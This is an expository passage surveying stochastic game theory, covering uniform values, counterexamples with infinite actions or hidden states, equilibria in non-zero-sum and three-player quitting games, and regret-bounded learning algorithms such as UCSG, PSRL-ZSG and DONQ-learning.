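As in Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy, player 1's patience rises and falls with past payoffs, but here it never drops below its starting level. In hide or run, the payoff is 0 and the value is close to 1 while play is open, so player 1 resets the score after every open stage. The discount rate therefore never changes, and player 1 runs with the same probability at every open stage.

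To see why this works in general, start from what optimal play at rate λₜ guarantees at a single stage:

E[λₜrₜ + (1 − λₜ)v(sₜ₊₁)] ≥ v(sₜ),

where v is the discounted value at rate λₜ. Rearranging gives

E[v(sₜ₊₁)] ≥ v(sₜ) − λₜE[rₜ − v(sₜ₊₁)].

Player 2 can therefore worsen player 1's prospects only by letting player 1 earn more than the value of the new state, and the loss is at most λₜ times that excess. Player 1 adds the excess to the score, which lowers the discount rate and makes the next such loss smaller. If the discounted value did not depend on λ, player 1 could use λ = 1/d², where d is the score. As the score rises from 100 without limit, the total loss would be about 1/100² + 1/101² + 1/102² + …, or roughly 0.01. Player 1 can make this total as small as desired by starting with a higher score.

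In most games the discounted value depends on λ, so changing the rate also changes what player 1 can expect to receive. The proof needs Bewley and Kohlberg's series to limit this change. The series implies that the discounted values move only a finite total distance as λ falls to 0, so one can choose the relation between score and rate so that each change of rate alters the value by at most ελₜ.

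The expected discounted value of the current state never falls more than ε below its starting level, but the proof must still show that the payoffs are good. Apart from resets, the change in the score equals the payoffs received minus the values of the states reached, plus 4ε per stage. The score never ends below where it started, so the total payoff falls short of the total value of the states reached by at most 4ε per stage plus the resets' contribution.

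A reset contributes at most 1, and resets are rare in a long game. Because of the extra 4ε in the score, player 1's expected prospects, after a small correction for the current rate, rise by at least 2ελₜ at every stage. Prospects cannot exceed 1, so the expected sum of all the discount rates is at most 1/ε, and the expected number of stages at the starting rate is at most 1/(ελ₁), however long the game lasts. Renault concludes that player 1's expected mean payoff is at least the limit value minus 8ε in every sufficiently long game. This holds whatever strategy player 2 uses, and player 2 has a matching strategy, so the limit value is also the uniform value.

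The proof uses only two properties of the discounted values, their finite movement and the inequality for a single stage. Li and Sorin state the theorem for any family of targets with these properties that player 1 might aim at. They use it with the constant targets described above to cover recursive games with infinitely many actions.

### Infinitely many actions

Bewley and Kohlberg's proof needs a finite list of polynomial conditions. If players can choose from infinitely many actions, the values may fail to converge. This can happen even when the payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous and the action sets are compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded).

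Renault describes a simple example with a low state that pays 0, a high state that pays 1, and two absorbing states that pay 0 and 1. In the low state, player 1 chooses a number α, and play moves to the high state with probability α and to the absorbing 0 with probability α². In the high state, player 2 chooses β, and play moves to the low state with probability β and to the absorbing 1 with probability β². Each player wants to leave the state that is bad for them quickly, but a larger α or β also raises the risk of permanent loss. For small λ, the best choice of α or β is again about √λ.

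Player 2 may choose any β from 0 to 1/2, while player 1 may choose α only from 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, or 0. If player 1's best available α is c√λ, Renault's equations give a value of about 2c/(1 + c)². When λ is 1/256, 1/4,096 and so on, player 1 can choose √λ exactly, so c = 1 and the value tends to 1/2. When λ is 1/1,024, 1/16,384 and so on, player 1's nearest choices are half and twice √λ, so c is 1/2 or 2 and the value tends to 4/9. The value therefore keeps moving between 4/9 and 1/2 as λ falls to 0, and does not converge.

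A player cannot make up for the gaps in the list by randomising. The average of α² is larger than the square of the average α, so mixing 1/4 with 1/16 is riskier than choosing a number in between. In a finite game, a player can give an action any probability between 0 and 1, so the best probability can follow √λ smoothly.

In the original counterexample, from *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value* (Vigeral, 2013), both players choose from an interval, and the transition probabilities oscillate infinitely often as the actions approach 0. Neither the discounted nor the finite-horizon values converge. The values can swing across the full range of payoffs. According to Vigeral, there is a game with payoffs of 1 and −1 in which player 1 can guarantee 1 if the number of stages is an even power of 10, and player 2 can hold player 1 to −1 if it is an odd power.

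Infinite action sets cause no problem if nothing oscillates in this way. Bolte and colleagues study games whose data are definable, which ensures, among other things, that any set of numbers constructed from them is a finite union of intervals and points. Renault's list and Vigeral's transitions both violate this condition. Bolte and colleagues prove that a uniform value exists for, for example, games with polynomial transitions and definable action sets. The payoffs only need to be continuous, so most of the difficulty lies in the transitions. Vigeral explains that a small change in the payoffs changes the discounted value only slightly, whatever λ is, but a small change in the transition probabilities can change it a great deal.

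### States the players cannot see

Hidden states cause the same failure with finitely many states and actions. *Zero-sum repeated games* (Ziliotto, 2013) constructs a game with seven states and two actions per player in which the discounted values do not converge. The players take turns, see every action and payoff, and receive public signals, but they cannot always tell which state they are in. The game refutes two conjectures Mertens made in the 1980s. One was that every finite zero-sum repeated game has a limit value, even with hidden states and private signals. The other was that a player who knows everything the opponent knows can guarantee that value.

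Since the players share all their information, they also share a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. The game is equivalent to one in which this belief is the state and both players see it. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so there is no longer a finite list of polynomial conditions. In Ziliotto's game, each player in effect chooses how many favourable signals in a row to wait for before taking a risk. Player 1 can choose any whole number, but player 2 can choose only even numbers. Player 2's options therefore have gaps, like player 1's list in Renault's example, and whether the number that would be best falls into a gap depends on λ.

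This requires both hidden states and an opponent. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that a single player who receives only signals about the state still has a uniform value, provided there are finitely many states, actions and signals.

Hidden states also make the limit value sensitive to how often the players act. Novikov (2024), in *Zero-Sum State-Blind Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration*, divides each stage into many shorter ones and scales down the payoffs and the probabilities of leaving a state in proportion. This leaves the limit value unchanged when the players see the state, but Novikov gives an example in which it changes when they don't.

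### Imprecise time preferences

The uniform value covers long games of unknown length and games with small, unknown discount rates. Neyman extends the idea to all stage weights that add up to 1 and never increase over time, which he calls impatient valuations. These include n-stage averages, discounting, and mixtures of several discount rates, which might describe a committee whose members discount the future at different rates.

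Each such valuation is a weighted average of n-stage averages. If w₁, w₂, … are the weights of the stages, the n-stage average has weight n(wₙ − wₙ₊₁). The averages over N stages or fewer have a combined weight of at most Nw₁. Suppose a strategy does well in every game of at least 10,000 stages. If no stage has a weight above one in a million, at most 1% of the valuation depends on shorter games, so the strategy does well under this valuation too.

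Neyman also asks what happens if players know their valuation only approximately. A small change in the valuation can change which strategy is exactly optimal. In his example, a single player chooses once between receiving 1 now and 0 ever after, or 0 now and 1 ever after. The first option is worth w₁ and the second 1 − w₁, so the optimal choice changes at w₁ = 1/2. But near that point the two options are worth almost the same, so a player who shifts probability gradually from one to the other as w₁ passes 1/2 loses little.

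Neyman proves that this remedy is available in every finite zero-sum stochastic game. For any ε > 0, one can assign to each valuation an ε-optimal strategy that changes gradually with the valuation and is still ε-optimal for all valuations within some fixed distance. The value of the game also changes gradually with the valuation. The distance between two valuations is the largest difference between their weights at any one stage, so the average over 10,000 stages and the average over a million stages are less than 0.0001 apart. A strategy that remains ε-optimal despite small errors in the valuation must therefore work for all very long games at once, which is what the uniform value requires. Neyman proves that the two properties are equivalent, even in games with infinitely many states or actions.

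Neyman proves a similar equivalence for games with general payoffs. Approximate equilibria that survive small errors in the players' valuations exist exactly when, for every ε > 0, a single strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium in all sufficiently long games, with nearly the same payoffs in each. Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has such profiles. It is still unknown whether every finite game with three or more players has them.

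## Games that are not zero-sum: when patient equilibria do not approach average-payoff equilibria

In a finite zero-sum game, the discounted values converge to the uniform value as the discount rate λ falls to 0. Every finite discounted game with general payoffs has a stationary equilibrium, but these equilibria need not lead to average-payoff equilibria in the same way. Sorin (1986), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game*, shows this with a two-player variant of the Big Match, refuting what he calls a natural conjecture. In each cell of the table, player 1's payoff comes first.

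| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 at this and every later stage | 0, 2 at this and every later stage |
| Bottom | 0, 1, and play continues | 1, 0, and play continues |

Player 1 has the same payoffs as in the Big Match, but player 2 no longer loses what player 1 gains. Player 2 wants to choose left when player 1 plays bottom, and right when player 1 plays top.

A player's threat value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. Player 1's threat value is 1/2, the value of the Big Match, and player 2's is 2/3. If player 2 plays left with probability 2/3 at every stage, player 2's expected payoff is 2/3 against both top (1/3 × 2) and bottom (2/3 × 1). Player 1 can hold player 2 to just above 2/3, but needs a strategy that responds to past play, like Blackwell and Ferguson's. No equilibrium can give either player less than their threat value, so every equilibrium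 gives player 1 at least 1/2 and player 2 at least 2/3.

### The same discounted payoff at every discount rate

Multiply all totals by λ, and suppose that the open game is worth u to player 1 and w to player 2. Let s be the probability of top and t the probability of left. In a stationary equilibrium both players randomise, so each must be indifferent between two actions:

- For player 1, top gives t and bottom gives (1 − t)λ + (1 − λ)u. Both must equal u, so t = u = 1/2.
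- For player 2, left gives (1 − s)[λ + (1 − λ)w] and right gives 2s + (1 − s)(1 − λ)w. Both must equal w, so s = λ/(λ + 2) and w = 2/3.

The equilibrium payoffs are therefore exactly the threat values. Sorin proves that history-dependent strategies cannot improve on them. The argument for player 2 is:

1. Let w now be the highest payoff that player 2 gets in any discounted equilibrium, and look at the first stage of that equilibrium. If player 1 were certain to play top, player 2 would choose right, and player 1 would do better with bottom. If player 1 were certain to play bottom, player 2 would have to choose right with positive probability, since otherwise player 1 would switch to top. Right pays player 2 nothing at that stage, and the rest of the game is worth at most w, so player 2 would get at most (1 − λ)w, which is less than w. Hence player 1 randomises, and so does player 2.
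2. If play stays open, the players continue with another equilibrium, which gives player 2 at most w. Therefore w ≤ (1 − s)[λ + (1 − λ)w] and w ≤ 2s + (1 − s)(1 − λ)w.
3. Eliminating s leaves 3λw ≤ 2λ, so w is at most 2/3.

A similar argument limits player 1 to 1/2. Since λ cancels in the last step, patience makes no difference. For every n, the n-stage game also has (1/2, 2/3) as its only equilibrium payoff per stage.

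The players lose by waiting, because together they receive 1 per stage while play is open and an average of 3/2 per stage once it has closed. With s = λ/(λ + 2), exactly two thirds of the discounted weight falls on open stages for every λ, because more patient players keep the game open for proportionally longer.

### The average-payoff equilibria

A finite delay does not change the long-run average payoff. The same stationary strategies, with s positive and t = 1/2, give an average of (1/2, 1), because play eventually closes and player 2 then receives 0 or 2 with equal probability. They are no longer an equilibrium, since player 2 could get 2 by always choosing right. The limiting strategies as λ falls to 0 are not an equilibrium either. Thuijsman (1992), in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games*, points out that in the limit player 1 never plays top, which leaves player 2 with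 1/2, although always choosing left would give 1.

No pair of stationary strategies is even an approximate equilibrium under the average payoff. Thuijsman gives a short reason in *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*. If player 1 ever plays top, player 2 can get 2 by always choosing right, and if player 1 never does, player 2 can get 1 by always choosing left. Either reply leaves player 1 with 0, but player 1 can secure approximately 1/2 with a history-dependent strategy.

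Sorin proves that the average-payoff equilibria give exactly the payoffs (a, 2(1 − a)) with a between 1/2 and 2/3. Suppose play stayed open for ever with a substantial probability. After some stage player 1 would hardly ever play top again, and the players would share a total of 1 per stage. Their threat values add up to 7/6, so at least one player would get at least 1/12 less than their threat value and would deviate. Play must therefore close almost certainly. If it closes against left with probability a, player 1 averages a and player 2 averages 2(1 − a). Player 1 accepts this only if a is at least 1/2, and player 2 only if a is at most 2/3.

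These payoffs lie on the segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). At every point on that segment, at least one player gets at least 1/9 more than in the discounted equilibrium. The gap is the same whether the discount rate is 0.1 or 0.000001.

### Threats based on past play

In Sorin's construction, player 2 chooses left with probability a at every stage. Player 1 follows a version of Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy in which the count falls by 1 − a after each left and rises by a after each right. As in the original, player 1 is more likely to play top when the count is low. If player 2 keeps to the agreed probability, the count neither rises nor falls on average. It keeps returning to low values, so player 1 eventually plays top.

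The count also discourages player 2 from deviating. If player 2 chooses left too often, the count falls and player 1 soon plays top, probably against left, which gives player 2 nothing for ever. If player 2 chooses right too often, the count rises and player 1 almost stops playing top, but player 2 gets nothing from each choice of right. By keeping play open, player 2 can get at most about a per stage, which is no more than 2(1 − a) as long as a ≤ 2/3. Player 1 has no reason to deviate either, because player 1 gets 1 − a per stage from bottom and a from closing, which is at least as much.

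Vrieze and Thuijsman found a more general method in 1989, which starts from the discounted equilibria and adds threats. Suppose player 2 is meant to choose between left and right by tossing a fair coin at each stage, while player 1 plays top with probability one in a million. Player 1 checks player 2's choices in blocks of 10,000 stages and, if player 2 chose right more than 53% of the time in a block, switches to a strategy that holds player 2 to about 2/3. A fair coin almost never exceeds that limit, and play has only a 1% chance of closing during a block. Choosing right all the time would then earn player 2 about 0.68 instead of 1, and staying just under the limit would gain only about 0.06. Stricter tests over longer blocks, with a smaller probability of top, make that gain as small as the players like.

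Both constructions give ε-equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, and they work in every sufficiently long finite game. Such games therefore have ε-equilibria with payoffs near (1/2, 1), although all their exact equilibria pay (1/2, 2/3). The reason seems to be that both sides of the inequality 3λw ≤ 2λ are about the size of λ, the weight of a single stage, so a fixed tolerance ε is larger than both once λ is small enough.

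### Three players who take turns

With three players, threats may be of no use at all. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze showed this in *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997) with a game in which each player either continues or quits at every stage. Play stays open, and everyone receives 0, as long as all three continue. As soon as anyone quits, the payoffs are fixed for ever:

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
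|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three players can be seated in a circle so that the same payoff rule applies to each. A player who quits alone gets 1, the next player gets 3, and the third gets 0, so each player would like the previous one to quit.

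Suppose the players use stationary strategies and quit with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at every stage. Under the average, this is never an equilibrium:

- If nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0, and any player could get 1 by quitting.
- If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 gets 0 but could get 1 by quitting at the first stage.
- If only players 1 and 2 ever quit, player 2 would do better to continue and collect 3 when player 1 quits.
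- If all three sometimes quit, player 1 gets 1 − p₃ by quitting at once and p₃(3 − 2p₂)/(p₂ + p₃ − p₂p₃) by never quitting. Player 1 is willing to quit only if the first is at least as large as the second, which requires p₂ ≥ 2p₃. In the same way, player 2 requires p₃ ≥ 2p₁ and player 3 requires p₁ ≥ 2p₂. Together these give p₂ ≥ 8p₂, which is impossible.

By symmetry, the second and third cases cover each individual player and each pair of players. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze also rule out stationary ε-equilibria for small ε.

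Discounting restores a stationary equilibrium by making delayed payoffs worth less. At λ = 0.01, for example, the players are in equilibrium if each quits with probability 0.0096 at every stage, which gives each a payoff of 0.990. As λ falls to 0, the quitting probability falls to 0 and the payoffs approach (1, 1, 1). Under the average payoff, the same strategies would give each player about 4/3, but a player who switched to never quitting would get about 3/2, so nobody would want to quit.

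Until someone quits, the only possible history is that everyone has continued, so players can condition only on the stage number. A player who quits when they should not ends the game before anyone can punish them. The stage number is still enough for the following equilibrium. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at stage 1, player 2 does the same at stage 2, and player 3 at stage 3. They repeat this cycle until someone quits.

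The expected payoffs g satisfy

g = ½(1, 3, 0) + ¼(0, 1, 3) + ⅛(3, 0, 1) + ⅛g,

so g = (1, 2, 1). If player 1 continues at stage 1, it is player 2's turn and the payoffs rotate to (1, 1, 2). Solan, in *Uniform Equilibrium*, uses these numbers to check each player's choice at stage 1:

| | Payoff from quitting | Payoff from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ | ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 |
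| Player 3 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 |

No player gains by deviating at this stage, and the later stages are the same with the roles rotated. Waiting forever does not help, because the other two players will end the game anyway.

A player can also spread a turn over several stages. If player 1 quits with probability 1/3 at one stage and 1/4 at the next, the total probability of quitting is still 1/2, and the expected payoffs between the two stages are (1, 1.5, 1.5). Solan shows that the payoffs reachable by taking turns form the edges of the triangle with corners (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1). At every point on these edges the three players' payoffs add up to 4, while the discounted equilibrium payoffs above add up to less than 3, so in this game too the discounted equilibrium payoffs do not approach the average-payoff ones.

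Neither gap can occur in irreducible games, where limits of discounted stationary equilibria are average-payoff equilibria. The ergodicity assumption that Zhang and Mu make for their learning algorithm rules out both Sorin's game and the cyclic one.

### Classes of games with an equilibrium

Sorin's game and the cyclic game both have what Solan calls a uniform equilibrium payoff. This means that for any ε > 0, a single ε-equilibrium yields approximately that payoff in every sufficiently long game. Nobody has found a finite game without such a payoff.

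Vieille's 2000 theorem for two-player games extended Vrieze and Thuijsman's 1989 result for absorbing games, according to Solan and Vieille's *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025).

In 1997, Thuijsman and Raghavan proved that average-payoff equilibria exist in games of perfect information, where only one player has a choice in each state, for any number of players. These equilibria can still require threats, as a two-player example in Thuijsman's survey shows. In state 1, player 1 can take a permanent payoff of (2, 1) or gamble. The gamble leads to a permanent payoff of (3, −1) or to state 2, with equal probability. In state 2, player 2 can send play back to state 1 or keep it in state 2, where both players receive 0.

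If player 2 always sends play back, player 1 gambles until it reaches (3, −1), and player 2 would rather have kept play in state 2. If player 2 never sends play back, the gamble is worth only 1.5 to player 1, who takes (2, 1) instead. But then player 2 would gain by sending play back whenever play started in state 2. Thuijsman shows that the game therefore has no stationary ε-equilibrium. In the equilibrium he constructs, player 1 always takes (2, 1), and player 2 sends play back if player 1 has never gambled but otherwise keeps it in state 2 for ever.

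Solan proved in *Three-Player Absorbing Games* (1999) that every three-player game with a single non-absorbing state has an average-payoff equilibrium. The proof first caps each player's payoffs before absorption at that player's threat value. It then follows stationary discounted equilibria of this modified game as λ falls to 0. If the limiting strategies still lead to absorption, they form an ε-equilibrium when combined with suitable threats.

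If play does not close in the limit, the limiting payoffs are a weighted average of what the players receive while play is open and what they receive after it closes. If all the weight is on the open stages, the players can use threats to keep play open forever. Otherwise, the payoffs after closing must be at least as good for everyone as the limiting payoffs, because the players receive no more than their threat values while play is open. In games with the quitting structure of the cyclic game, this is enough for the players to take turns. In the cyclic game, the payoffs after closing average (4/3, 4/3, 4/3), so each player gets more than the 1 they get by quitting alone. General three-player absorbing games require an additional combinatorial argument.

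A four-player game need not have such a cycle. In every class of general-sum games solved earlier, there is an ε-equilibrium in which the players stay close to fixed stationary strategies, test one another's behaviour statistically and punish the first to fail. Solan describes a four-player game, which he constructed with Vieille, where such strategies cannot support any equilibrium payoff.

### Equilibria with a correlation device

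Existence is easier to prove if the players can receive outside signals. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, a device sends each player a private signal at every stage, which the player can treat as a recommendation, and no player gains by disobeying. Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game, with any number of players, has a uniform equilibrium payoff of this kind. Their device can base new signals on its earlier ones but does not observe the play. Players punish only someone who disobeys a recommendation, whereas a statistical test for deviations has a small chance of failing an honest player.

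In the cyclic game, such a device can help by picking one of the three players at random at stage 1, privately telling that player to quit, and announcing at stage 2 whom it picked.

If everyone obeys, each player's expected payoff is 4/3. A player who was told to quit gets 1 by obeying. If player 1 is told to quit and refuses, the game is still going when the announcement comes, so the others know who disobeyed. Player 2 then quits for certain and player 3 quits with probability 1/2, which gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1/2 from either action. A player who was not told to quit expects 3/2 from continuing and 1/2 from quitting, so obeying is best for everyone. Without a device, some player always gets at most 1 in equilibrium, because the first player to quit with positive probability cannot earn more than 1 by quitting.

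Weaker devices are enough in some classes of games. Solan and Vohra proved in 2002 that absorbing games need only one private signal to each player before play begins. Quitting games, such as the cyclic one, are absorbing games where each player can only continue or quit. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) cites a similar result, that quitting games with any number of players have an ε-equilibrium if everyone sees a new public random signal at each stage.

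### The open problem

In July 2026, Neyman called it a foundational open problem whether every finite game has an equilibrium without a device. The partial results published since then have not settled the question.

In December 2025, Solan and Vieille settled a new class of absorbing games, in which payoffs are 0 while play stays open and positive after it closes. They also impose a condition on the action profiles that keep play open. Two such profiles are linked if they differ in only one player's action, and no connected group of profiles may consist of all combinations of some set of actions for each player. Every group therefore contains a profile from which several players can close the game together although none of them can do so alone. The condition excludes the cyclic game, where the only profile that keeps play open forms a complete set of combinations by itself.

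Simon and colleagues study stopping games, in which the payoffs may also depend on when the first player stops and on random events that everyone observes. In November 2026 they proved that every three-player stopping game whose payoffs satisfy a boundedness condition on expectations has an ε-equilibrium. In their proof, players who have no other way to coordinate take turns, as in the 1997 game. For four or more players, the proof requires that future events always contain enough fresh randomness, as an endless series of public coin tosses does, so that the players can use these events in place of a public correlation device. Simon and colleagues do not know whether the result holds without this condition. In continuous time, by contrast, some three-player stopping games have no approximate equilibrium, even when their payoffs do not change over time.

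## Learning against an unknown opponent: three algorithms and their assumptions

So far, the players have known the payoffs and transition probabilities. A player who has to discover the transition probabilities during play loses payoffs while learning. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) studies such a learner as player 1 in a zero-sum game with average payoffs. The learner sees every state, payoff and past action, and the opponent may use any history-dependent strategy.

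They measure the learner's losses by regret against the value of the game. If J is the average value and r₁, r₂, … are the learner's payoffs, the regret after T stages is

R_T = TJ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

Suppose the value J is 0.5 and the learner has collected 470 after 1,000 stages, so the regret is 500 − 470 = 30. If regret grows more slowly than the number of stages T, the learner's mean payoff is at least J in the long run. If it grows in proportion to T, the mean payoff stays below J by a fixed amount. Regret can also be negative, because a weak opponent may let the learner average more than J per stage (Cravic, Gast and Gaujal, 2023, *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective*).

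### One wrong door

Low regret is impossible in some games. Suppose the learner starts in a hall with two doors and chooses one at each stage. Either choice pays 1. One door leads back to the hall and the other to a cellar, where every stage pays 0 and the opponent decides whether to let the learner out. A player who knows where the doors lead always takes the safe one, so the value from the hall is 1.

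A learner who does not know which door is safe must make the first choice without information. Under any rule, that choice is wrong with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of the two possible arrangements of the doors. After a wrong choice, the learner knows which door is safe, but if the opponent never opens the cellar, the learner cannot choose again and receives nothing after the first stage. The expected regret in that arrangement is therefore at least (T − 1)/2, or about 500,000 after a million stages.

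If the game restarted in the hall every 100 stages, the learner would lose 99 from the same mistake once, then take the safe door in all later episodes. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) studies this episodic setting and defines regret as the sum, over K episodes, of the gap between an episode's value and the learner's expected payoff in it. The opponent can still be arbitrary, but it cannot make the losses from a mistake continue past the end of the episode.

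### Two conditions on the diameter

Without restarts, the learner needs some other way to recover from mistakes. Wei and colleagues consider two conditions, each of which requires a finite bound D on the mean time to get from any state to any other:

- Finite diameter: for any two states and any stationary strategy of the opponent, the learner has a stationary strategy that gets from the first state to the second in at most D stages on average.
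- The stronger condition: play gets from any state to any other in at most D stages on average, whatever stationary strategies the two players use.

The game with the cellar satisfies neither condition. If the opponent had to open the cellar with probability at least 0.1 at each stage, the game would have diameter 10, and the learner would lose at most 10 in expected payoff by choosing a wrong door. Being able to get from every state to every other by cooperating is not enough, because the opponent could open the cellar at once but nothing forces them to open it.

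The machine that breaks with probability 0.1 at each stage has diameter 10, since a good machine takes 10 stages on average to break and the owner can repair it in one. It does not satisfy the stronger condition, because it never returns to the good state if the owner never repairs it.

Both conditions exclude the Big Match and Hide or run, which have absorbing states. Wei and colleagues prove that under either condition, the value is the same from every state and both players have optimal stationary strategies. The average-payoff optimality equation then has a solution whose bias function has span at most D. The learner therefore only has to find a near-optimal stationary strategy in an unknown game, not one with memory.

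### UCSG: optimism within a confidence set

R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, was an early algorithm for this problem. Like many later algorithms, it plans optimistically, as if uncertain options will turn out well. The user must choose an accuracy ε beforehand and know how long the average payoff takes to come within ε of its limit. Wei and colleagues improve on it with UCSG (Upper Confidence Stochastic Game), which needs neither number. By their comparison, R-MAX needs on the order of D³S²A/ε⁶ stages to reach accuracy ε, against DS²A/ε³ for a version of UCSG that controls both players, where S is the number of states and A is the number of action profiles. With D = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first expression is 100,000 times the second.

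UCSG divides play into phases and keeps the learner's strategy fixed during each one. A phase has four steps:

1. For each state and action profile, estimate the transition probabilities from the frequencies observed so far.
2. Form a confidence set of all models that are statistically compatible with those frequencies. With high probability, the true game is in this set in every phase.
3. Find the model in the set with the highest game value, to within a small error, and a stationary strategy that secures this value in it.
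4. Play that strategy until some action profile has occurred in some state as often during the phase as in all earlier phases together. Its count has then doubled, and a new phase begins.

Suppose there are two states and four action profiles, the game lasts a million stages, and the learner accepts a 5% risk that the true game ever falls outside the confidence set. If one profile has led to the good state in 70% of its uses, the learner treats any probability up to 94% as possible after 100 uses, but only up to 72% after 10,000.

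The third step can be done as a single computation, even though the confidence set contains infinitely many games. Wei and colleagues give the learner extra, imaginary actions for choosing the transition probabilities from the confidence set. They then solve this larger game by value iteration, making the state sometimes stay where it is to prevent oscillation.

The value of the optimistic model is at least the true value, apart from the small planning error. If the learner's payoffs match this value, the learner has little or no regret. If they fall short, some transitions must differ from those in the model, and the learner observes them and corrects its estimates. An opponent can delay the discovery of a damaging action by not using it, but the action doesn't lower the learner's payoffs until the opponent uses it.

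Ending a phase only when a count doubles prevents the learner from changing strategy too often. In a million stages, each combination of state and action profile can end a phase at most about 21 times. With 10 states and four profiles in each, there are at most about 840 phases.

The opponent, however, may change strategy at every stage. To analyse a phase, Wei and colleagues replace the opponent's behaviour with an imaginary stationary strategy. Its action probabilities in each state are the averages of those the opponent used on visits to that state during the phase. They can't construct this strategy until the phase has ended, but they use it only in the proof.

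Under the stronger condition, the time to travel between states remains bounded even against this imaginary strategy, which limits the loss from one misjudged transition. The regret is then of order D³S⁵A + DS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term does not grow with T but can be very large. With D = S = 10 and A = 4 it is 400 million, so if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative for the first 400 million stages.

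Under finite diameter alone, the learner can always find a way to reach a given state, but the strategy in use may not be one that does so. The bound on travel times therefore fails. In the proof, Wei and colleagues instead cut the T stages into blocks of H stages and treat each block as a separate finite game. This introduces two costs:

- Replacing the average by blocks costs at most about D per block, or DT/H in total.
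- Errors in the estimated transitions cost about S√(HAT), which grows with H because an error can affect more of a longer block.

The two terms are equal when H = (D²T/(S²A))^(1/3), and each is then (DS²AT²)^(1/3), which grows like T^(2/3). With D = S = 10, A = 4 and T = 1,000,000, the best block length is 63 stages and each term is about 159,000.

### PSRL-ZSG: playing a sampled game

Jafarnia Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2024), in *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, avoid the blocks. They posted the first version of their result in 2021 as *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*. In their algorithm, PSRL-ZSG, the learner knows the payoffs and begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities, then updates it by Bayes' rule after each stage.

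At the start of each episode, the learner draws one model at random from the updated distribution, solves the average-payoff optimality equation for it and plays the resulting stationary strategy. An episode is the period between changes of strategy, and the game does not restart when a new one begins. An episode ends when the count of some action profile in some state has more than doubled since the episode began, or once the episode is one stage longer than the previous one. If only the length rule applied, a million stages would contain about 1,400 episodes.

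The learner does not need to be optimistic, because at the start of an episode the sampled game and the true game have the same distribution given what the learner has observed. Suppose the learner gives probability 0.7 to a game with value 0.6 and probability 0.3 to a game with value 0.4. The true game and the sampled game then both have an expected value of 0.54. The learner can therefore compare payoffs, on average, with the known value of the sampled game.

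Let J′ and h′ be the average value and bias function of the sampled game. Since the learner plays optimally in that game, whatever the opponent does at stage t,

J′ − E[rₜ] ≤ E′[h′(sₜ₊₁)] − h′(sₜ),

where E′ is the expectation under the sampled transition probabilities. If these probabilities were correct, adding up the inequalities would show, as it does in a known game, that an episode costs at most B, a bound on the span of the bias function. If the sampled probabilities are wrong, each stage costs up to B times the error more.

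A profile that has occurred n times in a state has an estimation error of about √(S/n). These errors sum to about S√(AT) over all T stages, so they contribute BS√(AT) to the regret. There are at most about √(SAT) episodes, up to a logarithmic factor, and each adds B to the regret, which does not change the order of the bound. Jafarnia Jahromi and colleagues therefore obtain regret of the order BS√(AT) under finite diameter. The inequality holds for every action of the opponent, so the proof does not need a stationary substitute for the opponent's strategy. It also does not need a finite block length, so there is no DT/H term to balance.

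Their regret is averaged over the prior as well as over the course of play, so it can be low even if the learner does badly in a game that the prior makes unlikely. If a game has prior probability 0.001 and the learner loses 1 per stage in it for a million stages, this adds only 1,000 to the averaged regret. The guarantee also assumes that the game is drawn from the learner's prior, so it may not hold if the user chose the prior for convenience.

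### DONQ-learning: an artificial discount

The first two algorithms keep an estimate of every transition probability and repeatedly solve a whole game. Cravic and colleagues propose a less demanding method, DONQ-learning, short for decentralized optimistic Nash Q-learning. It is model-free, meaning that the learner estimates the value of actions without estimating transition probabilities. With 1,000 states and four profiles in each, the learner stores 4,000 numbers, while a full table of transition probabilities has four million entries.

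The learner pretends that payoffs are discounted by γ = 1 − 1/H. An entry Q(s, a) in the table is an optimistic estimate of the total discounted payoff after action profile a in state s. All entries start at H, the largest total possible when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After each stage, the learner

1. adds together the payoff received, γ times the estimated value of the next state, and a bonus that shrinks as the profile becomes more familiar;
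2. moves the entry for the profile just played part of the way towards this sum;
3. solves the matrix game formed by the estimates for the state just visited, using for each entry the lowest estimate so far, and plays the resulting mixed action the next time play is in that state.

The step size is (H + 1)/(H + n) at the nth use of a profile, so early observations change the estimate more than later ones. The learner updates only one state at each stage, and the computation this takes does not depend on the number of states. However, the learner must know an upper bound on the diameter to set the bonus.

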